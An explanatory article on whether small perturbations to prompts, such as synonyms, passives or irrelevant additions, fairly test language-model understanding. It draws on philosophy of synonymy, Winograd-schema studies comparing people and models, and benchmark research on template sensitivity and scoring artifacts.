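# Trivial changes to prompts and fair tests of understanding in language models

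## What a trivial change to a prompt can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to other text, called the prompt. Researchers test these models mostly by asking them questions, often from benchmarks, which are standard collections of questions with known answers. A correct answer may come from understanding, from a similar question in the model's training data, or from a pattern in the wording. Many researchers therefore make a small, deliberate change to a question, called a perturbation, and ask it again. When the change looks trivial to people and the model then fails, some researchers conclude that it never understood the question, and others dispute this. How much a failure can show depends first on what the change did to the question.

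### Kinds of change

An example from school arithmetic is "Maria has $12 and shares it equally among 3 children. How much does each child get?" The answer is $4.

A meaning-preserving rewording changes the words of a prompt but not the question or its answer. For example, a researcher could replace "$12" with "12 dollars" and "shares" with "divides". *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses changes about as simple as these. Its dataset has 677 pairs of problems based on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. In 336 pairs the number format changes ("60%" becomes "60 percent"), and in the other 341 the characters' names change.

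The researcher could also keep the original wording and add the sentence "One of the children already has $2." Each child still gets $4. This is an irrelevant addition, meaning information that the researcher intends not to affect the correct answer.

If "3 children" becomes "4 children", the answer falls to $3, although the same principle (divide the sum by the number of children) solves both versions. This is an answer-changing alteration. A well-known example makes the container in a psychological test story transparent. A model that repeats its old answer passes if the researcher only reworded the question, but fails if the researcher changed the facts so that the answer is different.

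A change can also ruin the question for people but not for the model. Suppose the prompt reads "raMia sha $12 dna ehsras ti yqluale gmnoa 3 nlhceidr", with the rest scrambled in the same way. Many people would give up. If a model still answered $4, nobody would infer that the people had never understood division. Yet researchers draw an inference of the same form when a model fails and people succeed.

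Milder damage can also obscure a prompt's meaning for people. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), human judges checked whether prompts full of artificial typing errors kept the overall meaning of the clean originals and the key information needed for the task. Both survived in 88.3% of the prompts at the lightest level of damage, 76.7% at the middle level and 63.3% at the heaviest. According to the paper, the changes in model scores therefore reflect lost content as well as altered spelling. At the heaviest level, more than a third of the prompts no longer fully conveyed the original task, so a wrong answer to one of those is poor evidence that bad spelling confuses the model.

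### Three senses of "trivial"

A change can seem trivial because the meaning stays the same, because people find the new question easy, or because only a few characters differ. Changing "$12" to "12 dollars" is trivial in all three senses, which may be why they are so easy to confuse. But it is not hard to find a change that is trivial in one sense and not in another.

| Change to the question about Maria | Same meaning | Easy for people | Small in the text |
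|---|---|---|---|
| "$12" becomes "12 dollars" | yes | yes | yes |
| "$12" becomes "a number of dollars equal to the least common multiple of 4 and 6" | yes | no | no |
| "3 children" becomes "13 children" | no | no | yes |
| A new question: "A baker puts 10 rolls into 2 bags, the same number in each. How many rolls are in each bag?" | no | yes | no |

Removing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) gives the example "Do not postpone what you seek to do", which becomes the opposite advice without "not". Wahle also gives pairs that share no words but have the same meaning, such as "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do".

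The size of a change in the text is the easiest to measure, usually by edit distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service that rewrites prompts automatically, combines this count, scaled for length, with a language model's judgment of whether the meaning stayed the same. The model judged 313 pairs of original and rewritten text, three times each. The two measures were nearly unrelated. The median distance was 0.13 for changes to single characters and up to 0.52 for rewrites by a model, and the judge still took the texts for the same question. The judge found that formatting changes always preserved the meaning, but that word-level changes did so in only 74% of cases, although people tend to think of these as harmless synonyms.

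Neither measure shows whether people find the original and perturbed questions equally easy. The judge in *perturber* is a language model, and its verdict that two questions mean the same thing does not establish that people answer both equally well. To find that out, researchers need a human control group that answers the same original and perturbed questions as the model being tested.

### When two wordings mean the same

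Researchers who reword a question usually claim that its meaning has not changed. They use quite different standards for sameness of meaning, and philosophers of language have explained why no single standard is obviously right.

The most practical standard is based only on the answer. *Brittlebench* (2026), a framework for testing how sensitive models are to the form of a prompt, counts two versions as equivalent if the expected answer stays the same and the change neither removes nor alters information that the answer needs. This standard is easy to apply but permissive. It allows the added sentence about the child who already has $2, so it puts an irrelevant addition in the same class as a rewording. It also allows new names for the characters, though "Maria has $12" and "Elena has $12" are claims about different people. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison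 Graphs* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a language model checks that each rewrite keeps the same intent, constraints and meaning, and neither adds nor removes a requirement. This excludes more changes, but it leaves the checking model to interpret "the same meaning".

#### Truth conditions

A more exact standard is that two sentences must be true in exactly the same circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) describes two claims as necessarily equivalent if they are true at the same possible worlds, meaning ways things could have been. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) aimed to keep truth conditions the same in their rewordings. One of their examples is an exam question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who held that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option in the original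 is "Hierarchy of needs". One version changes a sentence from the active to the passive voice and keeps the options the same. Another uses synonyms throughout, and the correct option becomes "Ladder of necessities".

The version with synonyms shows how hard the standard is to meet. "Hierarchy of needs" is the established name of a theory, and a psychology student who knows the theory well might hesitate over a ladder of necessities. The model that did the rewriting had instructions to keep specialist terms, but it replaced them here. Kostić and colleagues don't report testing the reworded questions on people, so nobody can say how many students would have hesitated.

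Sameness of truth conditions is also a coarser standard than it sounds. Salmon objects in *Synonymy* that it treats plainly different claims as the same. "Water covers most of the Earth's surface" is true at the same possible worlds as that sentence with "and water is a chemical compound" added, because water could not have been anything else. A researcher could also add "7 is a prime number" to the question about Maria without changing its truth conditions. By this standard, adding an irrelevant statement to a prompt can still produce a perfect rewording if the statement is a necessary truth.

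Salmon also sets out several criteria for synonymy from the logician Alonzo Church, who ranked them from strict to loose. Under the strictest, roughly, two sentences are synonymous only if one can be turned into the other by replacing components with strict synonyms, without any rearrangement. "Romeo loves Juliet" and "Juliet is loved by Romeo" are therefore not synonymous on that criterion. Changing the Maslow question from active to passive would fail it too, although few examiners would object to the change.

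#### Reports of belief

One reason for wanting something stricter is that people can accept one sentence and reject its equivalent. The encyclopedia's article on hyperintensionality gives this pair:

- You have 40% chances of succeeding.
- You have 60% chances of failing.

The sentence about success and the one about failure are true in exactly the same circumstances. Yet psychological studies of framing have found that people believe more readily in a good outcome after reading the sentence about success. Replacing one sentence with the other in a report of what somebody believes can therefore change whether the report is true. The finding also matters for comparisons between models and people, since a model that changed its answer between these two sentences would be doing something people do too.

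Names produce the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the example of Lois Lane, who does not know that Clark Kent is Superman. "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" must both be true or both be false, but "Lois believes that Superman is strong" seems true and "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems false.

The philosopher Benson Mates argued in 1950 that even swapping exact synonyms can make a true sentence false. Suppose that "doctor" and "physician" mean precisely the same thing. The sentence "Nobody doubts that whoever believes that doctors are happy believes that doctors are happy" is true. Replacing the last "doctors" with "physicians" can make it false, because somebody may doubt that everyone who believes that doctors are happy also believes that physicians are happy. Perhaps they have met a speaker who accepts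 "Doctors are happy" but rejects "Physicians are happy". Mates thought that the argument would work against any adequate account of synonymy.

Saul Kripke replied that a speaker who agrees that doctors are happy but denies that physicians are happy must be under some linguistic or conceptual confusion, so others should not infer the speaker's beliefs directly from the words. He suggested that an observer who does so anyway is also confused. *Interpretative Modesty*, a 2018 article in *The Journal of Philosophy*, agrees that the speaker is confused but not that the observer is. It argues that a person can use a word competently without holding the right views about what competent use requires of others.

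Kripke's diagnosis of the speaker is close to the one researchers make when a model answers two synonymous questions differently. But the phrase "linguistic or conceptual" allows two explanations. The speaker may have a false idea of what doctors are, or may never have learned the word "physician" properly. Either could also explain a wrong answer to the question with the ladder of necessities.

#### Conversational implications

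Two sentences can also differ in what a listener takes the speaker to suggest. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called such a suggestion an implicature and explained it by the assumption that people in a conversation cooperate. One maxim they normally follow is "Be relevant". In one of Grice's examples, a driver says that the car is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The driver may conclude that the garage is open, or at least may be, even though the passer-by didn't say so, because the answer would be irrelevant if it were closed.

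The maxim is a particular problem for tests that add irrelevant information. Grice noted that surplus information may mislead hearers because they suppose it has some point. For example, a researcher might deliberately add to an arithmetic question the irrelevant fact that one child already has $2. A careful reader, who has good reason to expect that the fact matters, may wonder whether "get" means "end up with" and answer $6 for that child.

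Rewordings carry a smaller risk of this kind. Grice held that most implicatures survive when the speaker says the same thing in other words, because the listener works them out from what the speaker said. The exceptions depend on how the speaker says it. For example, a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" close to the score of a song, instead of "sang", suggests that the performance was dreadful. The order of clauses can also matter. Bianchi (2013), in *Implicating*, sets out Grice's view that "and" does not itself mean "and then" or "and therefore". On that view, "Tom ate the shrimp and got food poisoning" has the same truth conditions as "Tom got food poisoning and ate the shrimp", but only the first suggests that the shrimp made Tom ill. Swapping the clauses would therefore change a reading test that asks what made him ill.

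Context can also give two different kinds of sentence the same function. Wahle points out that "Can you pass the salt?" is a question and "Please pass me the salt" is a request, but at the dinner table both are used to ask for the salt.

### How a rewording reaches the model

A language model receives a prompt as a sequence of numbers. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on the list. From this sequence, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program selects one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probability of an answer with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, after a prompt x, is therefore the product P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × …, and every factor depends on x. Changing "$12" to "12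 dollars" in a prompt changes the sequence, and therefore changes x. Training may bring the answer probabilities for the two prompts close together, but nothing in the procedure makes them equal.

A small change in a model's probabilities can change its answer. Suppose the token "4" has a probability of 0.51 and "3" has 0.49 after one wording, and the probabilities are swapped after another. A program that always selects the most likely token will answer differently, although each probability has changed by only 0.02. *Fragile Reasoning* selects tokens this way, which removes chance from the comparison, and records a "flip" whenever the model solves the original problem but fails the variant. It doesn't count problems that the model solves only after the rewording.

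Rewording a prompt also changes what happens inside the model. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewrites with the same meaning shifted internal measurements strongly, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning. The paper draws no conclusion about meaning from this, because its edits altered content and surface form together.

### What a test score stands for

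Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how well that ability shows on a particular test under particular conditions. A child may know how to divide 12 by 3 and still get Maria's question wrong because of poor reading or a noisy room. Reading is an auxiliary demand here, which means the question requires it in addition to the ability the examiner wants to measure. Heavy auxiliary demands lower a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure.

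Perturbations can add such demands unintentionally. The least common multiple of 4 and 6 adds a second calculation to a question about division, and the child's $2 adds a guess about what the examiner wants. With the ladder of necessities, the student has to recognise a theory without its name. In each case, a lower score may reflect the extra demand, which people may face as much as models do.

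## Pronoun puzzles reworded seven ways and given to people as well

In an early study, *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) gave people and language models the same well-known pronoun puzzles before and after small changes. The models are now old, but the comparison shows how hard it is to tell whether a change hurts the performance of people or models more.

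### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The puzzles come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Each puzzle is a short text with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people or things. The puzzles come in pairs that differ only in a word or phrase. One puzzle reads "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", and its partner replaces "heavy" with "weak".

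The test-taker has to decide whether "he" is the son, as in the first sentence, or the man, as in the second. Grammar allows both readings, so the test-taker has to know something about lifting and weight. Replacing "heavy" with "weak" changes the answer, so the challenge included a perturbation from the start.

Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed the challenge in 2012 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. They wanted puzzles that people find easy but that a computer cannot solve from word statistics, such as how often "heavy" occurs near "son". But later researchers judged that word association might still reveal the answers to 13.5% of the puzzles. By 2019 a model with extra training on similar puzzles answered 90.1% correctly. Abdou and colleagues wanted to know whether such models had learned to reason about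 the sentences or had picked up accidental patterns that would fail when the wording changed.

### Seven changes and a human control

They started from 285 sentences, such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where "he" refers to Sid. They then changed each sentence in up to seven ways.

| Change | Sentences changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New names or synonyms | 285 | John explained his theory to Jad … |
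| Opposite gender | 155 | Lucy explained her theory to Emma … |
| Singular to plural, or the reverse | 253 | Sid and Johnny explained their theory to Mark and Andrew … |
| Different tense | 281 | Sid is explaining his theory to Mark … |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 220 | The theory was explained by Sid to Mark … |
| Added adverb | 283 | Sid diligently explained his theory … |
| Added relative clause | 283 | Sid, which we had seen on the discussion panel with Chris, explained … |

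Few of these seven changes strictly preserve meaning. The passive and good synonyms come close. A new tense or a second theorist changes what the sentence says, while the adverb and the relative clause are irrelevant additions. The correct answer stays the same in all seven, which is also the permissive standard used in *Brittlebench*. The relative clause in the example also uses "which" for a person and introduces a third man, Chris. Either could trip up a reader who understands who failed to convince whom.

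For the human control, Abdou and colleagues hired native English speakers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers earned 12 cents a sentence for choosing the more likely of two referents for the pronoun, which appeared in bold red type. Three workers answered each item, and the majority answer counted as the human one.

Taking the majority vote of three workers somewhat inflates the human scores. If each worker were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. The models' scores did not benefit from a majority vote. In practice, all three workers agreed on 82–83% of the items, or 78% after a change of gender.

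The crowd's majority was wrong on 99 of the perturbed sentences. Abdou and colleagues gave these to three linguistics graduate students, who could also mark a sentence as too ambiguous to solve. The students judged 10 ambiguous and solved 67 of the other 89, again by majority. Most of the crowd's errors were on sentences a careful reader could solve, so they look like failures of performance rather than competence. Of the 22 sentences the students also got wrong, 11 contained an added relative clause. The students saw only sentences the crowd got wrong, so they could not identify ambiguous ones on which the crowd happened to choose the expected answer.

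### Accuracy difference, pair accuracy and stability

Abdou and colleagues used three measures to compare answers before and after a change. One of them, the accuracy difference, is the accuracy on the perturbed sentences minus the accuracy on the originals they came from, so a negative number means accuracy fell. The comparison for each change leaves out originals that could not be changed in that way, such as the 65 that could not be switched between active and passive voice.

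Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the test-taker gets both sentences right, is a much harder standard. Someone who ignores "heavy" and "weak" and answers "the son" both times scores 50% on single sentences but zero on pairs. Random guessing gives 25% on pairs.

Stability is the share of perturbed sentences on which the test-taker gives the same answer as before:

S = (number of perturbed sentences i with p′ᵢ = pᵢ) / (number of perturbed sentences)

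Here pᵢ is the answer to the original sentence and p′ᵢ is the answer to its perturbed version. Stability does not depend on whether the answers are right, so a test-taker who wrongly thinks that the man is the heavy one in the original, and that the men are the heavy ones in the plural version, is still perfectly stable.

### What people and models did

BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were leading language models at the time. The researchers replaced the pronoun with a blank and took the candidate with the higher probability as the model's answer. They also tested two fine-tuned models, which had been trained further on a particular task. One was a version of RoBERTa trained on about 40,000 puzzles from WinoGrande. Crowd workers wrote this larger collection in the style of the Winograd challenge, with a blank in place of the pronoun.

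| Test-taker | Accuracy on originals | Average accuracy after changes | Average accuracy difference (points) | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 97.9% | 94.4% | −3.8 | 94.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 60.4% | −1.3 | 81.4% |
| XLNet | 64.6% | 61.6% | −2.8 | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | 64.3% | −5.2 | 79.3% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 72.3% | 70.0% | −2.8 | 85.1% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 88.4% | 87.6% | −1.1 | 95.2% |

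People's scores fell by more points than those of four of the five models, including BERT. Comparing only the drops is misleading, because BERT scored barely above chance before the rewording and had little room to fall.

#### The scale problem

Equal drops can mean different things when the starting scores differ. Suppose that chance is 50%, that people fall from 95% to 90%, and that a model falls from 65% to 60%. Both lose 5 points. Judged by errors, people are affected more, because their error rate doubles from 5% to 10% while the model's rises only from 35% to 40%. Judged by points above chance, the model is affected more, because it falls from 15 to 10, a loss of one third, while people fall from 45 to 40, a loss of one ninth.

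Abdou and colleagues point out that their results can be read as showing that either people or RoBERTa were more sensitive to the changes. The human error rate more than doubled, from 2.1% to 5.6%, while RoBERTa lost about a quarter of its margin above chance. Neither scale is the correct one, so we can't tell from the drops alone which reading is right.

For this reason they put more weight on stability, where the gap between models and people looks much clearer. The three models without fine-tuning kept 75–81% of their answers, and people kept 94%. But part of this gap follows from the gap in accuracy. With only two options, a person or model that changes an answer must be wrong in one of the two versions. People were wrong on about 2% of the originals and 6% of the perturbed sentences, so they could not have switched on more than about 8%. RoBERTa was wrong on about 30% and 36%, so it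 could have switched on up to about 66%, and it switched on 21%.

The fine-tuned RoBERTa was slightly more stable than people, although it made many more errors. It must have given the same wrong answer to both versions of roughly one sentence in ten. High stability therefore does not prove understanding, and only the weaker models had low stability.

#### Different weak points

The models and people were also most affected by different changes. RoBERTa kept only 61% of its answers when the characters changed gender and 69% when they received new names or synonyms. BERT kept 69% when singular became plural. People were least stable when relative clauses were added or the voice changed, keeping about 91% of their answers in each case. Abdou and colleagues cite earlier psychological research which found that passives are harder for people to process and that relative clauses strain working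 memory.

The contrast is less neat than this suggests. BERT kept 88% of its answers after a change of gender, and XLNet had nearly as much trouble with voice as with number. People were right on 92.3% of the sentences with switched gender, the same as for voice. They also took longer on some changes that seem harmless, about 19 seconds for gender and 20 for number, compared with 15 for the originals.

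Some of the strongest evidence against BERT came from the original pairs. In one, Alice is looking for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her quickly, either because "she" always has good luck or because "she" always wears a red turban. "She" is Alice in the first version and Jade in the second, but BERT gave Alice a much higher probability in both. It got the first version right by a wider margin than any other sentence, and the second wrong by the widest margin. The words that decide the answer had almost no effect, which is a more direct sign of missing comprehension than a lower score after a rewording. Pair accuracy detects this kind of failure because it counts a pair only when both answers are correct. It was close to ordinary accuracy for people and for the fine-tuned RoBERTa, but well below it for the models without fine-tuning.

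Fine-tuning on 2,558 WinoGrande puzzles greatly improved RoBERTa, and further puzzles helped less and less. The fine-tuned models still did worst on changes of voice and relative clauses, perhaps because there were few examples of either in the training data. Only about 5% of the WinoGrande sentences are passive and 6.5% contain a relative clause. Abdou and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning improved the models' reasoning. They note that people coped with the changes without practising on similar puzzles.

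### Recent models

Later models have largely closed the gap with people on the original puzzles. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed five bad questions from a set of 200 Winograd questions and tested the leading models of January 2025 on the other 195. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 3 errors, o1 made 5 on its highest setting, and two versions of GPT-4o made 10 and 12. The weakest model, Mistral Small, made 39. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy of 98.5% is about the level of the human majority in 2020, although on a cleaner set of questions.

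Some of the remaining errors were not due to bad questions. Most of the models failed on a story about somebody who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Here "it" refers to the coffee, though people usually fill pens with ink.

WinoGrande is harder, and the best evidence on perturbed versions of it comes from a translation. For *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025), specialists translated all 1,767 test items into Estonian and replaced the English names with Estonian ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7% in English and 93.7% in Estonian. Two people who labelled the Estonian items scored 95% and 92%. The scale problem almost disappears here because the model and people start with about the same score in English, where the reported human score is 94%.

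Five proprietary models averaged 88.2% in English and 87.8% in Estonian. The translators had repaired 89 faulty items, which probably hid a small loss in accuracy. Four large open models, which anyone can download, rose from 56.5% to 73.0% on the repaired items. A gain of that size would have added less than one point to the proprietary models' average. On items whose meaning was unchanged, the open models fell from 81.3% to 74.7%, which may reflect weaker Estonian as much as weaker reasoning.

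The quality of the rewording mattered too. On a simple machine translation, the proprietary models averaged only 81.4%. A translator who checked 1,617 of these items found that the meaning had changed in 246. Even in the careful human translation, one of the two people marked 22 items as undecidable and the other marked 106, and they agreed on only eight.

Models seem to do less well on paraphrases in English. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, rewrote WinoGrande sentences so that the blank came at the end, and all ten models in their main comparison did worse. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 78% to 70%, and from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 original Winograd puzzles. Many of those puzzles appear in common training data, but scores also fell on WinoGrande items that were probably not in the models' training data, so memorisation cannot fully explain the drop.

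The scoring changed along with the wording, however. For "The man couldn't lift his son because the _ was so heavy", the researchers would insert each candidate and compare the probabilities of the words after it. When the blank was at the end, no words followed it, so they compared the probabilities of "man" and "son" themselves. Scoring can matter a great deal. Gemma 2 27B got 66% on the unchanged sentences in this study, while its developers had reported 83.7% on WinoGrande, possibly on a different part of it. The study also had no control in which people solved the paraphrases. Gevers and colleagues report that three of the researchers checked 100 paraphrases for grammar and the position of the blank, and at least two accepted 97. The drop may therefore come from the new wording, the new scoring or both. The models were also already old in 2025.

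In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) argues more generally that language models do well on standard tests of this kind but often fail when the context changes slightly. For example, one system rated "a person breathing" as highly plausible but "a dentist breathing" as not. The experiments behind this example used systems based on RoBERTa, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2025. A stronger objection is Porada's finding that methods that raise scores on Winograd-style puzzles do not always help with pronouns in ordinary texts. This casts doubt on the construct validity of the puzzles, even when a model solves them all.

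A newer study, *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o with people on sentences such as "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question". GPT-4o chose the expected person in 79.5% of cases and people did so in 76.8%, if a "probably" counts as a choice. Scores still differed by gender. Counting only confident answers, GPT-4o was right on 52% of the sentences about men and 35% of those about women, while people were right on 53% and 49%. The sentences about men and women were separate halves of the dataset, not the same sentences with the names switched.

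The dataset also contains sentences with no clue to the answer, such as "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon". People answered "mostly ambiguous" much more often for these sentences. GPT-4o did so only slightly more often, and Llama 3.1 hardly changed its pattern of answers. It is a mistake to keep giving the same kind of answer when the clue has been removed.

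## Benchmark questions and grading instructions in equivalent wordings

Several of the changes to the pronoun puzzles altered what the sentences said. Other researchers have reworded standard benchmarks on a much larger scale while trying to keep their meaning. Scores usually fall, which may be due to the model, the way a program scores the answers, or a rewording that changed the question.

### Thousands of instructions for the same tasks

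A benchmark question usually reaches a model inside an instruction template, a fixed text with a gap for the question. Most benchmarks have only one template for each task. In 2024, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested how much results depend on the template in *State of What Art?*, using about 5,000 paraphrased templates across 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the paraphrases, and a team member removed any that were incoherent or did not fit the task.

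The choice mattered a great deal. In a task about homophones (words that sound alike), GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best of four OpenAI models with one instruction and the worst with another that meant the same. To measure this across all the templates for a task, the researchers used Kendall's W:

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m templates each rank n models, Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, and R̄ is the average of these sums. If two templates rank three models in the same order, the sums are 2, 4 and 6, and W is 1. If the two rankings are opposite, every sum is 4 and W is 0.

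On 10 simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, W was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder tasks, mostly reasoning, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. The choice of template had a statistically significant effect on performance on 21 of these 25 tasks.

The models are now old, and on the harder tasks an answer counted only if it matched the expected text exactly. The models did so poorly on these tasks that Mizrahi and colleagues tested only the 11 largest and added an example of the answer format to every template. That example may be one reason the rankings were steadier there, although the tasks and the set of models were different too.

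### Synonyms compared with changes in grammar

Kostić and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, not just the instructions around them. They compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models, which ranged from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, did the rewriting for both. It had to keep specialist terms and, in the synonym versions, list every replacement. In SQuAD, where a model must find the answer in a Wikipedia passage, Llama also had to leave the answer unchanged.

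For the grammatical versions, a parser (software that labels subjects, objects and other parts of a sentence) first identified which changes were possible. For instance, a sentence could go from active to passive only if it had a subject other than "it", a direct object and a main verb other than "have". Llama then made the change in the main clause only.

| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new grammar | Rank agreement (τ) with synonyms | Rank agreement (τ) with new grammar |
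|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (scored by word overlap) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (free answers on clinical cases, out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Kendall's τ compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs of models that stay in the same order, minus the number that change order, divided by the total number of pairs. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means two or three pairs changed order, and a τ of 0.87 means about 16 did. On SQuAD, for example, GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th place after the grammatical changes.

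Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface patterns of words than on abstract linguistic competence, and that rankings on complex tasks are fragile. On MMLU, the drop was large but similar across models. All 18 models that started above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points when words were replaced with synonyms, so the ranking hardly changed. Scores could fall together because all these models depend on familiar wording, but they would also do so if the rewriting had spoiled the same questions for every test-taker, people included.

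The rewording may have spoiled some questions. In the question about Maslow, "Hierarchy of needs" lost its usual name, but so did other options: "Goal-setting" became "Objective-establishing", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". For *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had human annotators check model-written paraphrases of 120 short texts. The annotators accepted 84% of GPT-4o's synonym versions and 71% of DeepSeek-V3's. About 45% of the rejected versions had changed the meaning, and nearly all the others sounded unnatural. The meaning had therefore changed in roughly 7% of GPT-4o's synonym versions and 13% of DeepSeek-V3's.

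A similar rate of faulty rewordings on MMLU could explain much of the 7.7-point loss. The comparison is rough, because a different model rewrote the MMLU questions and a change in meaning does not always change the answer. Still, the loss is too close to the likely rate of faulty rewordings to be a reliable measure of the models' weakness.

#### Whether larger models suffer more

On MMLU, larger models lost more points than smaller ones when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Kostić and colleagues infer that larger models are less robust on MMLU. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost fewer points than smaller ones.

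The scale problem from the pronoun puzzles also applies here. With four options, guessing gives about 25%. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7% and the smallest Gemma 3 at 13.3%, so neither had much accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 3B fell by 7.0 points from 58.0%, which is 21% of its margin above chance. The largest Qwen3 model fell by 9.4 points from 85.5%, but that is only 16% of its margin, so the larger model was more robust by this measure.

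### Probable and improbable text

Even a perfect synonym could affect a model, because it changes how common the text is. Language models mainly train to predict the next word of Internet text, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer or the prompt is probable text. They expected this even for tasks where a fixed rule gives the answer and probability should not matter.

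One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In one task, the models had to decode a simple cipher by moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the Internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English but has little to do with the letters in the prompt.

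The probability of the answer had a large effect too. GPT-4 put reversed sequences of words back in order with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. The probability of the prompt mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in a cipher, it got 21% of the probable ones right and 11% of the improbable ones.

This account fits the results of Kostić and colleagues fairly well. "Ladder of necessities" is a much rarer phrase than "Hierarchy of needs", while the passive version of the question keeps all the familiar words. But in a multiple-choice test the model normally answers with a letter, so a rewording changes only the probability of the prompt, which had a weaker effect than the probability of the answer in McCoy and colleagues' experiments. Kostić and colleagues also did not measure how probable their rewordings were. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old,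 so the size of these effects may be quite different in current models.

### Correct answers that the scoring missed

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring rather than the models. For example, on a benchmark of questions about stories, the usual program scores an answer by the words it shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", it gets half marks for a correct answer.

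Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. Many researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to each option as the next piece of text, instead of reading its reply. If a template asks for an answer in the form "I have chosen option B", the most probable next word is "I", and the probabilities of the options themselves may be a poor guide to what the model would have chosen.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates kept the questions the same but varied the wording of the instructions and, for multiple-choice questions, the option labels and the requested answer format. The researchers scored the answers in the usual ways and then again with another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave it the question, the correct answer and the reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

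On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under the usual scoring. With the model grader, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The models' rankings also became steadier.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
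| ARC-Challenge | 4 open-source | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open-source | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open-source | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open-source, 3 proprietary | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The figures are averages of Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of templates:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two templates. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means most pairs of templates gave the same ranking or differed by one such swap. An average of 0.50, as on GPQA, means the ranking still changed considerably.

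On MATH, the usual scoring program already accepts different ways of writing the same mathematical expression, and using a model grader made no difference. This supports the view that rigid scoring caused the trouble elsewhere.

#### What remains after better scoring

Human marking by Hua and colleagues shows that some of the sensitivity was real and not a product of rigid scoring. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under every template, but on GPQA only 52% did. Requiring the same result under all 12 templates is a demanding standard, though, because it gives a model many opportunities to change its answer.

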